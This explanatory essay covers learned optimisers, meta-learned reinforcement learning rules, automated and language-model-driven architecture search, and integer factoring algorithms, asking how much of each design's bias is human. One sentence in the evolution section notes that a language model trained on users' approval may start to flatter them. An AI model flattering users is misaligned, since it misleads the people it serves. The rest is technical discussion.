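A learned optimiser replaces the formula that turns the gradient g into changes in the weights with a network f that has weights φ of its own:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta g\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad w\leftarrow w+f_\varphi(g,\text{history of training})$$

An outer procedure uses the optimiser to train many networks and adjusts φ to lower their losses. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this at Google. Its optimiser runs an LSTM for each block of weights, and the LSTM sets up a small network that calculates the change to each weight. The practice tasks included training convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers of various sizes. Training the optimiser took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 333 years on one of Google's AI chips.

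Metz and colleagues compared untuned VeLO with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser whose learning rate they had tuned. VeLO was at least four times as fast on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO on a separate benchmark and didn't find it faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training loss. This test is better evidence of how far VeLO carries over, because VeLO's creators didn't choose the tasks. VeLO also requires the user to set the number of training steps in advance.

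### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, too, learned algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reported an early exception, a learned rule that was trained only on toy problems but worked moderately well on Atari games.

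A larger project at Google DeepMind followed five years later. A hand-designed algorithm such as DQN (2015) trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, using a target formula written by people. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a second network. This meta-network receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and its output determines how the agent is updated. The agents also make extra predictions that have no fixed meaning at first, and the meta-network can learn to use them. Many agents learn at once in different games. The outer procedure then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their rewards, and adjusts it to increase them. After training, some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how uncertain the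 agent's choice of actions would soon be.

Oh and colleagues trained two versions of the rule, Disco57 on 57 Atari games and Disco103 on 103 environments of several kinds. They tested both on three games that neither was trained on, including NetHack, which has very different observations and actions. They report that their rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 14 core-years. That is far less than VeLO took, though the chips may not be comparable.

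Disco103 did less well in Gaspard's own tests, where it beat DQN on only two of six games. The agents in these tests had small networks, received short lists of numbers instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, compared with up to 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. The rule still worked under conditions very different from those in which it was discovered, but it no longer had a clear advantage over DQN, a ten-year-old formula.

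Gaspard mainly wanted to know whether people had to make the practice games. In *GREMLIN*, random neural networks determine how the game's state changes and which actions earn a reward. After training for 224.8 million steps on 16 such games, the learned rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested, six of them made by people. It lost to DQN on all six. This was a single training run with a small budget, so it shows that training on random games can improve a learning rule, but not how much it can improve it.

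### Who trained the trainer?

People designed the procedures that trained all these learners. For example, McCoy and Griffiths adjusted starting weights with AdamW, and Gaspard trained the update rule with Adam. One can object that learning a bias only moves the human contribution up a level, and that adding another level of learning would only move it up again.

The objection is right that the chain can't start from nothing, as Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument shows. But the human share need not stay the same from one level to the next. Take an idealised learner that uses data D₁ to Dₙ from n separate tasks to choose between two biases, A and B. Bayes' rule gives:

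$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)}{P(B\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(D_i\mid A)}{P(D_i\mid B)}$$

The first term on the right is the designer's preference, which never changes, while the sum can grow with every task. Suppose the designer favours B by a million to one, but the data from each task are twice as likely under A as under B. After 20 tasks the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour of A.

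Training can thus weaken a designer's preferences but not remove a designer's restrictions, because no number of tasks can raise the probability of A if it starts at zero. The computer scientist Joel Lehman (2025) makes a similar point about DeepMind's rule in the commentary *AI that develops its own algorithms*. Lehman says that the design of the meta-network determines which learning rules the system can find, and that truly different kinds of reinforcement learning would need new human ideas.

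How much of a learned bias people specified also depends on where the tasks come from. The sharp edges in photographs come from the world, so a network that learns local filters from them learns something nobody wrote down. McCoy and Griffiths' languages all come from their Python file. Even compressed to a third of its size, that file would take up about 56,000 bits, more than twice as many as Karpathy's whole Transformer program compressed by the same factor. In that case, learning the bias added to what people had specified. Gaspard's games fall in between. Random numbers fill in the details, but Gaspard chose the general form. Gaspard also kept only games on which a variant of DQN beat simple patterns of actions, so a hand-designed learner helped choose what the learned one practised on.

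### The comparison with evolution

Lehman compares meta-learning with evolution, a slow process that produced fast-learning animals. No person designed evolution, so a chain of learners can evidently begin without any human bias. It can also begin with something fairly simple, because evolution needs little more than copying, variation and selection.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their behaviour to inherited brain structure and less to learning than AI researchers tend to assume. He also pointed out that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If Zador is right, evolution found short rules with large effects, much as people did with convolution, which makes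 what evolution produced look more like an architecture than a set of trained weights.

Evolution also had billions of years, a vast number of organisms and a world that supplied the tasks. An engineer has to use compute or human effort to provide each of these. Lehman adds that DeepMind's procedure makes successive small improvements along a single path, which seems unlikely to lead to endless innovation. The procedure also takes the reward as given, though choosing a good reward for a complicated real task is an unsolved problem. For example, a language model trained on users' approval may start to flatter them.

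Lehman suggests that language models that write code could explore possible learning rules more like a human research community does. Such models would bring in a different kind of human bias, because they learned about algorithms from what people had written.

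## Automated search for new architectures

When a system learns better starting weights or a better update rule, people still design its architecture. Architecture search automates that design too. A program generates candidate architectures, tests them and keeps the best, as the 2015 search over recurrent cells did. But people choose what the program may propose and how to judge the results, and both choices can carry a lot of human knowledge.

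### How a search works

Every architecture search needs a search space (the set of candidates the program can propose), a way of proposing candidates and a low-compute estimate of how good each one is. NAS-Bench-201, a test problem that Dong and Yang published in 2020, has a search space small enough to describe in full. Each network is a stack of identical cells for recognising small images. A cell has four points with six connections between them, and each connection carries one of five operations: a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, averaging over neighbouring pixels, passing the input on unchanged, or passing nothing on. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Dong and Yang fixed everything else, including the number of cells and the training procedure. Picking one cell takes less than 14 bits of information, so they had specified nearly all of the network before any search began.

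The simplest way to propose candidates is to pick them at random. An evolutionary search instead copies a good candidate and makes a small change, such as a different operation on one connection. A third option is to train a second network, the controller, to write descriptions of architectures. After each test, the controller's weights θ change as follows:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(a)$$

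Here a is the proposed architecture, P is the probability the controller gave it, R is a reward based on its accuracy, b is the average reward so far and η is the learning rate. The update makes architectures that did better than average more likely and the others less likely.

Training every candidate fully would cost far too much, so most searches use small networks or short training runs. Another approach, weight sharing, trains one large network that contains all the options at once. In DARTS, a 2018 method, every connection computes a weighted mixture of all the operations o:

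$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers α along with the network's ordinary weights, and at the end the search keeps the operation with the largest α on each connection. This takes very little compute. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists DARTS at 4 GPU-days and an evolutionary search from about the same time at 3,150.

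An estimate that takes little compute can also be badly wrong. On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS picked cells that classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while most searches get about 94%. The usual explanation is that DARTS favours connections that pass the input on unchanged, because these work from the first step of training, while a convolution has to be trained before it is useful. Later versions largely fixed the problem.

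### The first wave

Zoph and Le, at Google, started the modern field with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their controller was a recurrent network that specified the filter sizes, number of filters and connections of a convolutional network, one item at a time. It generated 12,800 networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10 using 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, close to that of the best human-designed networks. A second search produced a recurrent cell for word prediction, with a perplexity 3.6 points better than the previous best.

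In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le started an evolutionary search from the Transformer. The winning design kept self-attention and added convolutions, particularly in the early layers. It beat the original by 0.7 BLEU at about 7 million weights, but the advantage was smaller in large models. Narang and colleagues (2021) tested it and many other changes to the Transformer in a single code base, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

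*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to remove as much human design as possible. Its candidates were short programs with three parts, one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. Each part started out empty, and an evolutionary search filled it with basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Nobody supplied layers, gradients or a loss function, but the search still arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. On simplified image tasks, it went on to find two techniques that people already used, normalised gradients and the averaging of weights over time.

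AutoML-Zero's programs were tiny, but finding them took an amount of computation that *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls prohibitive. AutoML-Zero is still the best evidence that a search can find the basic ideas of the field without being given them. But people chose the tasks, the three-part form of the program and the operations, which included the linear algebra that neural networks are built from.

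*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to language models, starting from a working Transformer and searching over the low-level operations that make it up. Most of the benefit came from squaring the output of the ReLU in the feed-forward step and adding a small convolution after the queries, keys and values. With 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the compute to match one standard Transformer. This gain is larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues measured from a single change, though they tested different changes in much smaller models.

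### How close random search came

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar tested how much search methods contributed to results by drawing architectures at random from the space that DARTS used. Yu and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 error of 2.85% for the random search and 2.76% for DARTS. Each figure varies by about 0.09 points between runs, which is as large as the difference between them. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci similarly found in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020) that many methods struggled to beat the average architecture in their own search space.

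NAS-Bench-201 shows the same pattern. The figures below, collected in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026), are percentages of test images classified correctly. Each of the three searches tried 500 candidates. ImageNet16-120 is a set of very small photographs in 120 categories.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, designed by people | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
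| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85 | 71.71 | 45.24 |
| Evolution | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Best cell in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

Evolution beats random search by less than a point on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, none of the three beats the ResNet, and even the best possible cell beats it by only 0.4 points.

A short calculation explains why random search does so well. If a fraction p of the candidates are good, the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is:

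$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the designs in a space are good, 500 random draws have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. For a given number of draws, this chance depends only on the share of good designs, whatever the size of the space. When people build a space from convolutions and connections that already work, that share is high and even random sampling succeeds. If only one design in a billion were good, 500 draws would almost certainly miss them all. AutoML-Zero's space was much more like this, and evolution clearly beat random search there.

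Much of the first wave's success therefore came from search spaces that people had designed. The search methods added a few tenths of a point and sometimes saved a lot of computation, but people had already made most of the design choices and left only the last few to the search.

### ASI-Arch

A language model that can write code can search for architectures without being limited to a fixed list of operations. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, used language models to search for better linear attention, a recurrent form of attention whose memory is a matrix. Their system, ASI-Arch, starts from DeltaNet, a human design based on the delta rule.

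One language model proposes a change to an earlier architecture, explains the motivation and writes the code. Another checks that the idea isn't a near copy of an old one. The system then trains the network, sends any error messages back for repair, and has a third model analyse the results. The proposing model also receives ideas extracted from nearly 100 human papers on linear attention. Each design gets a fitness score:

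$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\big]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, using the logistic function σ to keep very large gains from dominating while still counting small ones. J is a score that a language model gives the design, based partly on its novelty and complexity.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks of about 20 million weights, each trained on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. Liu, Nan and colleagues retrained about 400 of the designs with 340 million weights and described 106 as state of the art. They then trained five finalists on 15 billion tokens. These averaged 48.2% to 48.5% on eight language tests, compared with 47.8% for Mamba2, 47.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 46.5% for DeltaNet, all designed by humans.

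These improvements are real but small, and they don't justify the title's comparison with AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game of its 2016 match astonished professional players. The count of 106 is also less impressive than it sounds. The first test was easy, since three quarters of all the small networks beat DeltaNet. It was also noisy, because the small networks answered only 500 questions per benchmark. Chance alone would typically shift an average over seven benchmarks by about 0.8 points, more than twice the difference between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at this size.

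Liu, Nan and colleagues also report a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful architectures grew in proportion to computing time. But any process with a constant chance of success, including random search, produces the same proportional growth. A more informative measure would be whether the best design kept improving as the search went on.

The designs stay close to their starting point. Most of those the paper describes in detail keep DeltaNet's memory, add short and long convolutions beside it, and use gates to control how much each branch contributes. The judge may have encouraged this. Its instructions put DeltaNet at 5 points out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so no design could score higher than the best human design on the scale.

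### A smaller search with a stronger baseline

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful search in the same area. The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer and stronger human design. Sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted as researchers, each with a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The team had 80 attempts and trained 63 networks of about 150 million weights. Designs that needed more compute per token got fewer training tokens, so every candidate used the same total compute.

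The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector b to the matrix memory C. For a label k, the two together predict the stored value:

$$\hat v=Ck+b$$

The vector contributes the same information for every label, while the matrix contributes information specific to each label. When the prediction is wrong, the network corrects the vector first, then fits the matrix to the remaining error. The table compares versions with 1.3 billion weights.

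| Design | Training tokens (billions) | Perplexity on WikiText | Common sense (%) | Retrieval, artificial tasks (%) | Retrieval, real texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.2 | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

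The searched design is best in every column, though sometimes by a small margin. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's because the baselines are current, the compute is equal, and the advantage remained after a ninefold increase in size.

The low-compute estimate still exaggerated the gain. The new design raised the score from 29% to 50% on a simplified retrieval test during the search, but from 26% to 30% on the full test at the same size. The two tests work differently, but some of the difference between the gains probably comes from picking the highest of 63 noisy scores. The choice of test also affected what the search found. When Liu, An and colleagues scored designs only on predicting text, the search produced a network that was much better on one prediction test and worse at common sense and retrieval.

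They also measured how much the organisation of the team mattered. The full team reached 1.04 on their combined score, where Gated DeltaNet-2 is 0. Without the profiles the best score was 0.54, and without private memories of earlier work it was 0.56. They ran each arrangement only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. If the profiles did help, they are a human contribution to the search, since people decided they would be useful.

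People also restricted the candidates. The agents could change only the recurrent layer's memory and how the network writes to it and reads from it. The depth, the width and the feed-forward step were fixed. Under these rules, the search could not have replaced the overall design of stacked layers with residual connections.

### When the model also draws the search space

AgentNAS, a system built by Jeong and colleagues, uses a language model to design the search space too. The model first designs complete networks for a task, gets their results after a shortened training run and tries again, up to 160 times. It then turns the best network into a frame with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search looks for the best combination, again with up to 160 tests. With 20 slots and eight alternatives for each, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations.

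Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 small tasks, from classifying heart signals to predicting how fluid flows through porous material. It beat the best published results on 11 of them, including some from networks that experts had designed for the task. The language model's first design already beat the published results on 10 tasks. When they repeated six tasks with ten random seeds each, the evolutionary search significantly improved the result on three. On images projected onto a sphere, the search cut the error from 45% to 39% in the main reported run, but the average error over ten runs fell only from 47% to 45%.

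Random search did about as well as evolution in these machine-made spaces, with each doing better on three tasks. einspace, a search space from 2024, allows a far wider range of designs because it uses a grammar to build networks from basic operations.

| Task | Error after 1,000 random tests in einspace (%) | Error after 160 random tests in AgentNAS's space (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising which language text is in | 12.99 | 0.46 |
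| Images made of four smaller ones | 69.10 | 11.28 |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 38.54 | 33.51 |

So Li and Talwalkar's lesson still holds, but a language model can now supply the search space. AgentNAS's space contains variations on a design improved over 160 earlier tests, which gives it a large advantage. But Jeong and colleagues also had the model build a space around an old, published network. On the spherical images, a search of that space reached an error of 54% after 160 tests, while einspace reached 66% after 500 from a similar starting point. Weaker language models sometimes failed to define the search space, even when they could design a good network.

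Yu and colleagues went further with EvoTreeNAD, which has neither a starting network nor a defined search space. It grows a family tree of architectures from an empty root. One language model suggests a design, another writes the code, and every tested network becomes a possible parent for new ones. To decide which branch to extend, EvoTreeNAD averages the best 10% to 20% of the scores in each branch, so a branch can still be extended after several failed experiments. For example, a branch with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a lower mean than a branch with five scores of 0.6, but the average of its top 20% is higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

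EvoTreeNAD's best network had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, the lowest in Yu and colleagues' comparison. But a 2019 search had reached 2.08% with a smaller network, and the methods used different training recipes. The more useful comparison is with repeatedly asking the language models for new designs without showing them earlier results, which is roughly random sampling from what the models already know. Over three runs, this gave an average error of 3.29%, against 2.75% for EvoTreeNAD with the same number of attempts. Building on earlier results clearly helped, but most of the performance came from the models' prior knowledge.

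The search also gets prior knowledge from its instructions, even though it starts from an empty root. Yu and colleagues told the model to draw on "empirical evidence from the literature" and mentioned attention heads, stages, blocks and typical depths of 12 to 18. They hid the name of the dataset but described 32 by 32 colour images with ten labels and about 50,000 examples, from which a language model could easily guess CIFAR-10. The winning networks combine familiar parts, such as Transformer layers and a convolutional block originally designed for phones.

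### What the laboratories' records show

Academic searches use small networks, so their results may reveal little about what the leading laboratories can do with much more compute and stronger models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Ordinary scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

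Something other than steady growth in compute has probably lowered the loss, but the loss record doesn't show whether it was a new architecture, better data, a better optimiser or a sudden increase in the training budget. Separating these causes would require training the old and new architectures on the same data with the same compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models.

METR's other report that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, gives more direct evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. But that help could be writing code, running experiments, preparing data or improving training after the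 base model is finished. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public figures therefore make it likely that AI contributes a lot to making better models, but they don't show whether it has contributed a better architecture.

### Is the bias of a machine-designed architecture human?

When a language model that learned about neural networks from human papers proposes an architecture that works in tests, the architecture's bias is arguably still human, because the model learned from people which ideas are worth trying. There is a good deal of evidence for this. Liu, Nan and colleagues traced 51.7% of the design ideas in ASI-Arch to the human papers it had been given and classed only 10.1% as original. In AgentNAS, three different language models given the fluid-flow task all proposed a Fourier neural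 operator, which people had invented for such problems. *ASIA* (2026), which describes an agent that builds models of physical systems, warns that such a search "may favour well-established modelling choices".

Yoshimura and colleagues started from a small image network and had a language model try to improve it through 100 candidates, each trained for a single pass through the data. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 28.6% when the model rewrote the code freely, to 33.4% when it chose among defined changes, and to 40.8% when an algorithm set roughly where and how to change the network and the model filled in the details. The language model's own judgement had evidently kept the search in a narrow region. But the best search also depended on people, because it used parts taken from more than a thousand modules in published code. Without that collection, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

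The other answer is that the design can't be hand-designed, because no person chose it. A human researcher also learns from papers, and we don't usually credit the result to those papers' authors. In Context-First DeltaNet, for example, the added vector builds on a published idea, but an agent found in an experiment that correcting the matrix before the vector made retrieval worse, so it decided on its own to correct the vector first.

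Resemblance to human designs is also weaker evidence of human bias in a search than it seems. AutoML-Zero was not given existing designs to copy, yet it found gradient descent and a two-layer network. Some human choices may be ones that almost any competent search would make.

On the definition used here, the second answer is right that an architecture that a program proposed and a test selected isn't hand-designed, though it contains human knowledge that the program absorbed. The first answer is mostly right about where the information came from. If each test shows only whether a design beats the best so far, 63 tests supply at most 63 bits. Real tests return several scores and so can supply more, but a working recurrent layer takes far more than 63 bits to describe, and most of the remaining information must have come from the language model or the starting design.

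The human share could shrink as searches get longer, because a language model's habits are mainly preferences, which enough evidence can overturn. In an early example, *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a language model design small image networks, trained it on the designs that worked, and repeated this 22 times. The average accuracy of its designs after one pass through the data rose from 28% to a peak of 51%, so training on its own results changed the kinds of networks it designed. The process added 455 networks that counted as new under a loose standard, which required only that a design's code overlap with every earlier one by less than about 90%. Khalid and colleagues don't claim that the networks beat human designs after full training.

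Some of the limits in these searches are restrictions, though. Khalid and colleagues let the model choose only among its 50 most likely tokens at each step, so at any given stage many programs had no chance of appearing. They also allowed only standard operations and at most 500,000 weights. People design such rules by hand, regardless of what proposes the candidates. The same is true of the fixed components around the recurrent layer in the search by Liu, An and colleagues.

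### Has a searched architecture replaced the Transformer?

No leading published language model is known to use an overall architecture found by automated search. The strongest open-weight models are still Transformers or hybrids of attention and recurrent layers, and their developers present these designs as the work of their own researchers. Companies with closed models disclose too little to rule out an exception.

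Individual parts found by search have done better. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used an automated search to find Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is now part of SwiGLU, though people had already proposed the same function under another name. Nvidia used Primer's squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models. In image recognition, the searched design EfficientNet (2019) led for a while, matching the accuracy of the best existing convolutional network with about an eighth of its weights. A search found EfficientNet's small base version, but people supplied the main building block and the rule for enlarging it.

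Searches probably haven't replaced the Transformer partly because of the computation they need. They require many trials, so they use small networks, and the LSTM's scaling curve shows how misleading a ranking at small scale can be. A new design also has to beat attention from the start, even though developers have spent years tuning software to attention. A searched recurrent layer such as Context-First DeltaNet avoids much of this problem, because it could replace one kind of layer in a hybrid and leave the rest unchanged. It dates only from October 2026, and the largest model in its published tests has 1.3 billion weights, about a two-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

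## Algorithms and hardware in integer factoring

Factoring an integer means finding the primes that multiply to give it. In his notes on Sutton's essay, Nielsen named it as an area where human insight still works best. Factoring is a cleaner test of insight against hardware than most AI problems because it needs no training data and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. The hand-designed knowledge its methods rely on is also very narrow, since facts about whole numbers don't help a program recognise speech.

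Most of the records concern RSA numbers, which the company RSA Security published as a challenge in 1991. Each is the product of two large secret primes, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor such products. The number in each name counts either decimal digits or binary digits (bits). RSA-250 has 250 decimal digits, while RSA-768 has 768 bits, or 232 decimal digits.

### Two squares with the same remainder

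Trial division tries to divide a number N by 2, 3, 5 and so on. Its one shortcut is to stop at the square root of N, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of a 250-digit number has 125 digits, so the search could take up to about 10¹²⁵ steps. At 10¹⁸ divisions a second, a machine would need up to about 10¹⁰⁷ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

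Pierre de Fermat found another approach in the 17th century. If N is the difference of two squares, x² − y², then it equals (x − y)(x + y), which gives two factors. Such squares are hard to find when the factors of N are far apart. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik noticed that x² and y² only need to leave the same remainder when divided by N. Then N divides (x − y)(x + y), and with luck one of its primes divides the first bracket and the other divides the second.

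Take N = 3,007, whose square root is about 54.8, and square the next few whole numbers.

| x | x² − 3,007 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 18 | 2 × 3² |
| 56 | 129 | 3 × 43 |
| 57 | 242 | 2 × 11² |

None of these differences is a square, but 18 × 242 = 4,356 = 66². The product 55 × 57 = 3,135 leaves a remainder of 128 when divided by 3,007, so 128² and 66² leave the same remainder. The difference 128 − 66 is 62, and the sum 128 + 66 is 194. The largest number that divides both 62 and 3,007 is 31, the largest that divides both 194 and 3,007 is 97, and 31 × 97 = 3,007.

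For a large N, a program collects many smooth values, which are values whose prime factors are all small. It notes which primes appear an odd number of times in each value, then looks for a set of values in which every prime appears an even number of times overall, so that their product is a square. Finding such a set means solving a system of linear equations in zeros and ones, which must have a solution once there are more smooth values than small primes. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison made this approach systematic in the 1970s. Not every solution gives a factor. When Januszewski and Heinrichs factored a 155-digit number (*CUDA-MPQS*, 2026), 11 of the 24 solutions they found gave a factor.

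### The quadratic sieve

Smooth values become very rare as N grows, and dividing every candidate by every prime on the list takes far too long. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from the early 1980s, avoids most of these divisions. A given prime divides the differences x² − N at regular intervals. In the example, 11 divides the value at x = 57, so it also divides those at 68, 79, 90 and so on. The program keeps a running total for every x. For each prime, it steps through the values of x at these intervals and adds the prime's logarithm to each total. A value is probably smooth if its total comes close to the value's logarithm.

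The method still has to find smooth values among numbers a little larger than the square root of N. For a 240-digit N, these numbers have more than 120 digits.

### The number field sieve

The number field sieve replaces each of these values with two smaller ones. John Pollard proposed the idea in 1988, and within a few years several mathematicians had turned it into a general method. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, explains how the sieve works. Emmanuel Thomé helped set several of the records and is one of the main authors of CADO-NFS, a free program that runs the sieve.

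The program first needs a polynomial f and a whole number m for which f(m) is a multiple of N. One way to get them is to write N in base m. In base 14, for example, 3,007 has the digits 1, 1, 4 and 11, which gives

$$f(x)=x^3+x^2+4x+11,\qquad f(14)=3007$$

A number field is a system of numbers that contains a root α of such a polynomial. Here, replacing α with 14 turns any polynomial equation between these numbers that has whole-number coefficients into a correct statement about remainders on division by 3,007. Each pair of whole numbers a and b therefore gives two values to test for smoothness:

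$$a-14b\qquad\text{and}\qquad a^3+a^2b+4ab^2+11b^3$$

The second value, called the norm, is used in place of a − bα. With a = −1 and b = 1, the two values are −15 and 7. The program collects pairs (a, b) for which both values are smooth and combines them into a square in the number field and a square integer. Replacing α with m then gives two squares with the same remainder.

The method works because two medium-sized numbers are both smooth, meaning they have only small prime factors, much more often than a single number with as many digits as the two combined. One pair in Thomé's examples has values of 44 and 83 digits, with no prime factor longer than 11 digits.

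### Running times

The quadratic sieve takes roughly

$$\exp\!\big((\ln N)^{1/2}(\ln\ln N)^{1/2}\big)$$

steps, and the number field sieve takes roughly

$$\exp\!\big(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\big)$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. Trial division takes exp(½ ln N). The power of ln N in the exponent is therefore 1 for trial division, 1/2 for the quadratic sieve and 1/3 for the number field sieve. The table gives the number of steps when the lower-order terms are ignored.

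| Digits in N | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 155 | 3 × 10⁷⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 250 | 10¹²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²³ |

The older sieve is about three times as fast as the newer one at 100 digits, but about 270 times slower at 250. The newer sieve resembles a network design with a larger scaling exponent, because its advantage appears only above a certain size and then keeps growing.

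Measurements roughly agree that the quadratic sieve is faster for small numbers. On one 96-core processor, Januszewski and Heinrichs factored RSA-100 in 106 seconds with the fastest quadratic sieve and in 263 seconds with the number field sieve in CADO-NFS. But CADO-NFS's own quadratic sieve took 292 seconds, so at this size the quality of the program matters as much as the method.

The formulas predict that the number field sieve becomes faster than the quadratic sieve at about 125 digits, while Januszewski and Heinrichs place the crossover at 100 to 110 digits in practice. They needed 701 GPU-hours to factor RSA-155 with the quadratic sieve, and they cite a report of a 155-digit factorisation with the number field sieve in about 29 GPU-hours. The quadratic sieve therefore took about 24 times as long, where the formulas predict four times, although the programs and probably the chips were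 different.

### Thomé's warning about extrapolation

Time estimates for larger numbers can be further off. In the formula for the number field sieve's running time, the entire exponent is multiplied by 1 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows without limit. People often set this term to zero to predict how long a much larger number would take to factor. Thomé calls this dangerous because there is no usable theoretical value for the term at any practical size.

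Thomé shows what can go wrong with a made-up term, sin(ln ln N)/ln ln N, which also shrinks to zero. It less than doubles the estimate for a 250-digit number, but for a 2,048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, it raises the estimate from about 10³⁵ steps to about 10³⁹. The computation needed by the real method also rises unevenly. The theory lets the degree of the polynomial grow without limit, but the degree used in practice is a small whole number, and going from 4 to 5 can change the amount of computation a lot.

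He thinks that existing software can support estimates up to 1,024 bits and that beyond this "all bets are off". This is a reason to be wary of figures like the one on the website *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which puts a 2,048-bit key at about 35 billion times as hard as the current record. The site labels the number as an extrapolation, and it is what the formula gives with o(1) set to zero. The formula works much better for comparing numbers of similar size. It predicts that RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, and by Thomé's figures it took 2.9 times as much.

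### Did insight outpace hardware?

Replacing trial division with the number field sieve cuts the work of factoring a 250-digit number by a factor of about 10¹⁰¹, far more than any conceivable improvement in hardware could. In this sense the claim is obviously true, but the comparison is not very interesting because nobody would attempt such a number by trial division. A more useful question is how much algorithms and hardware have each contributed to the growth in the size of record factorizations.

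Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Over roughly the same period, the computing work put into a record grew about ten-thousand-fold, although this figure is approximate because the unit for measuring the work changed in 2000. The growth came from more chips and longer runs as well as faster chips, and Grace found it unclear how much was due to hardware progress. She therefore didn't divide the credit for factoring between algorithms and hardware, but for other problems in the report she estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

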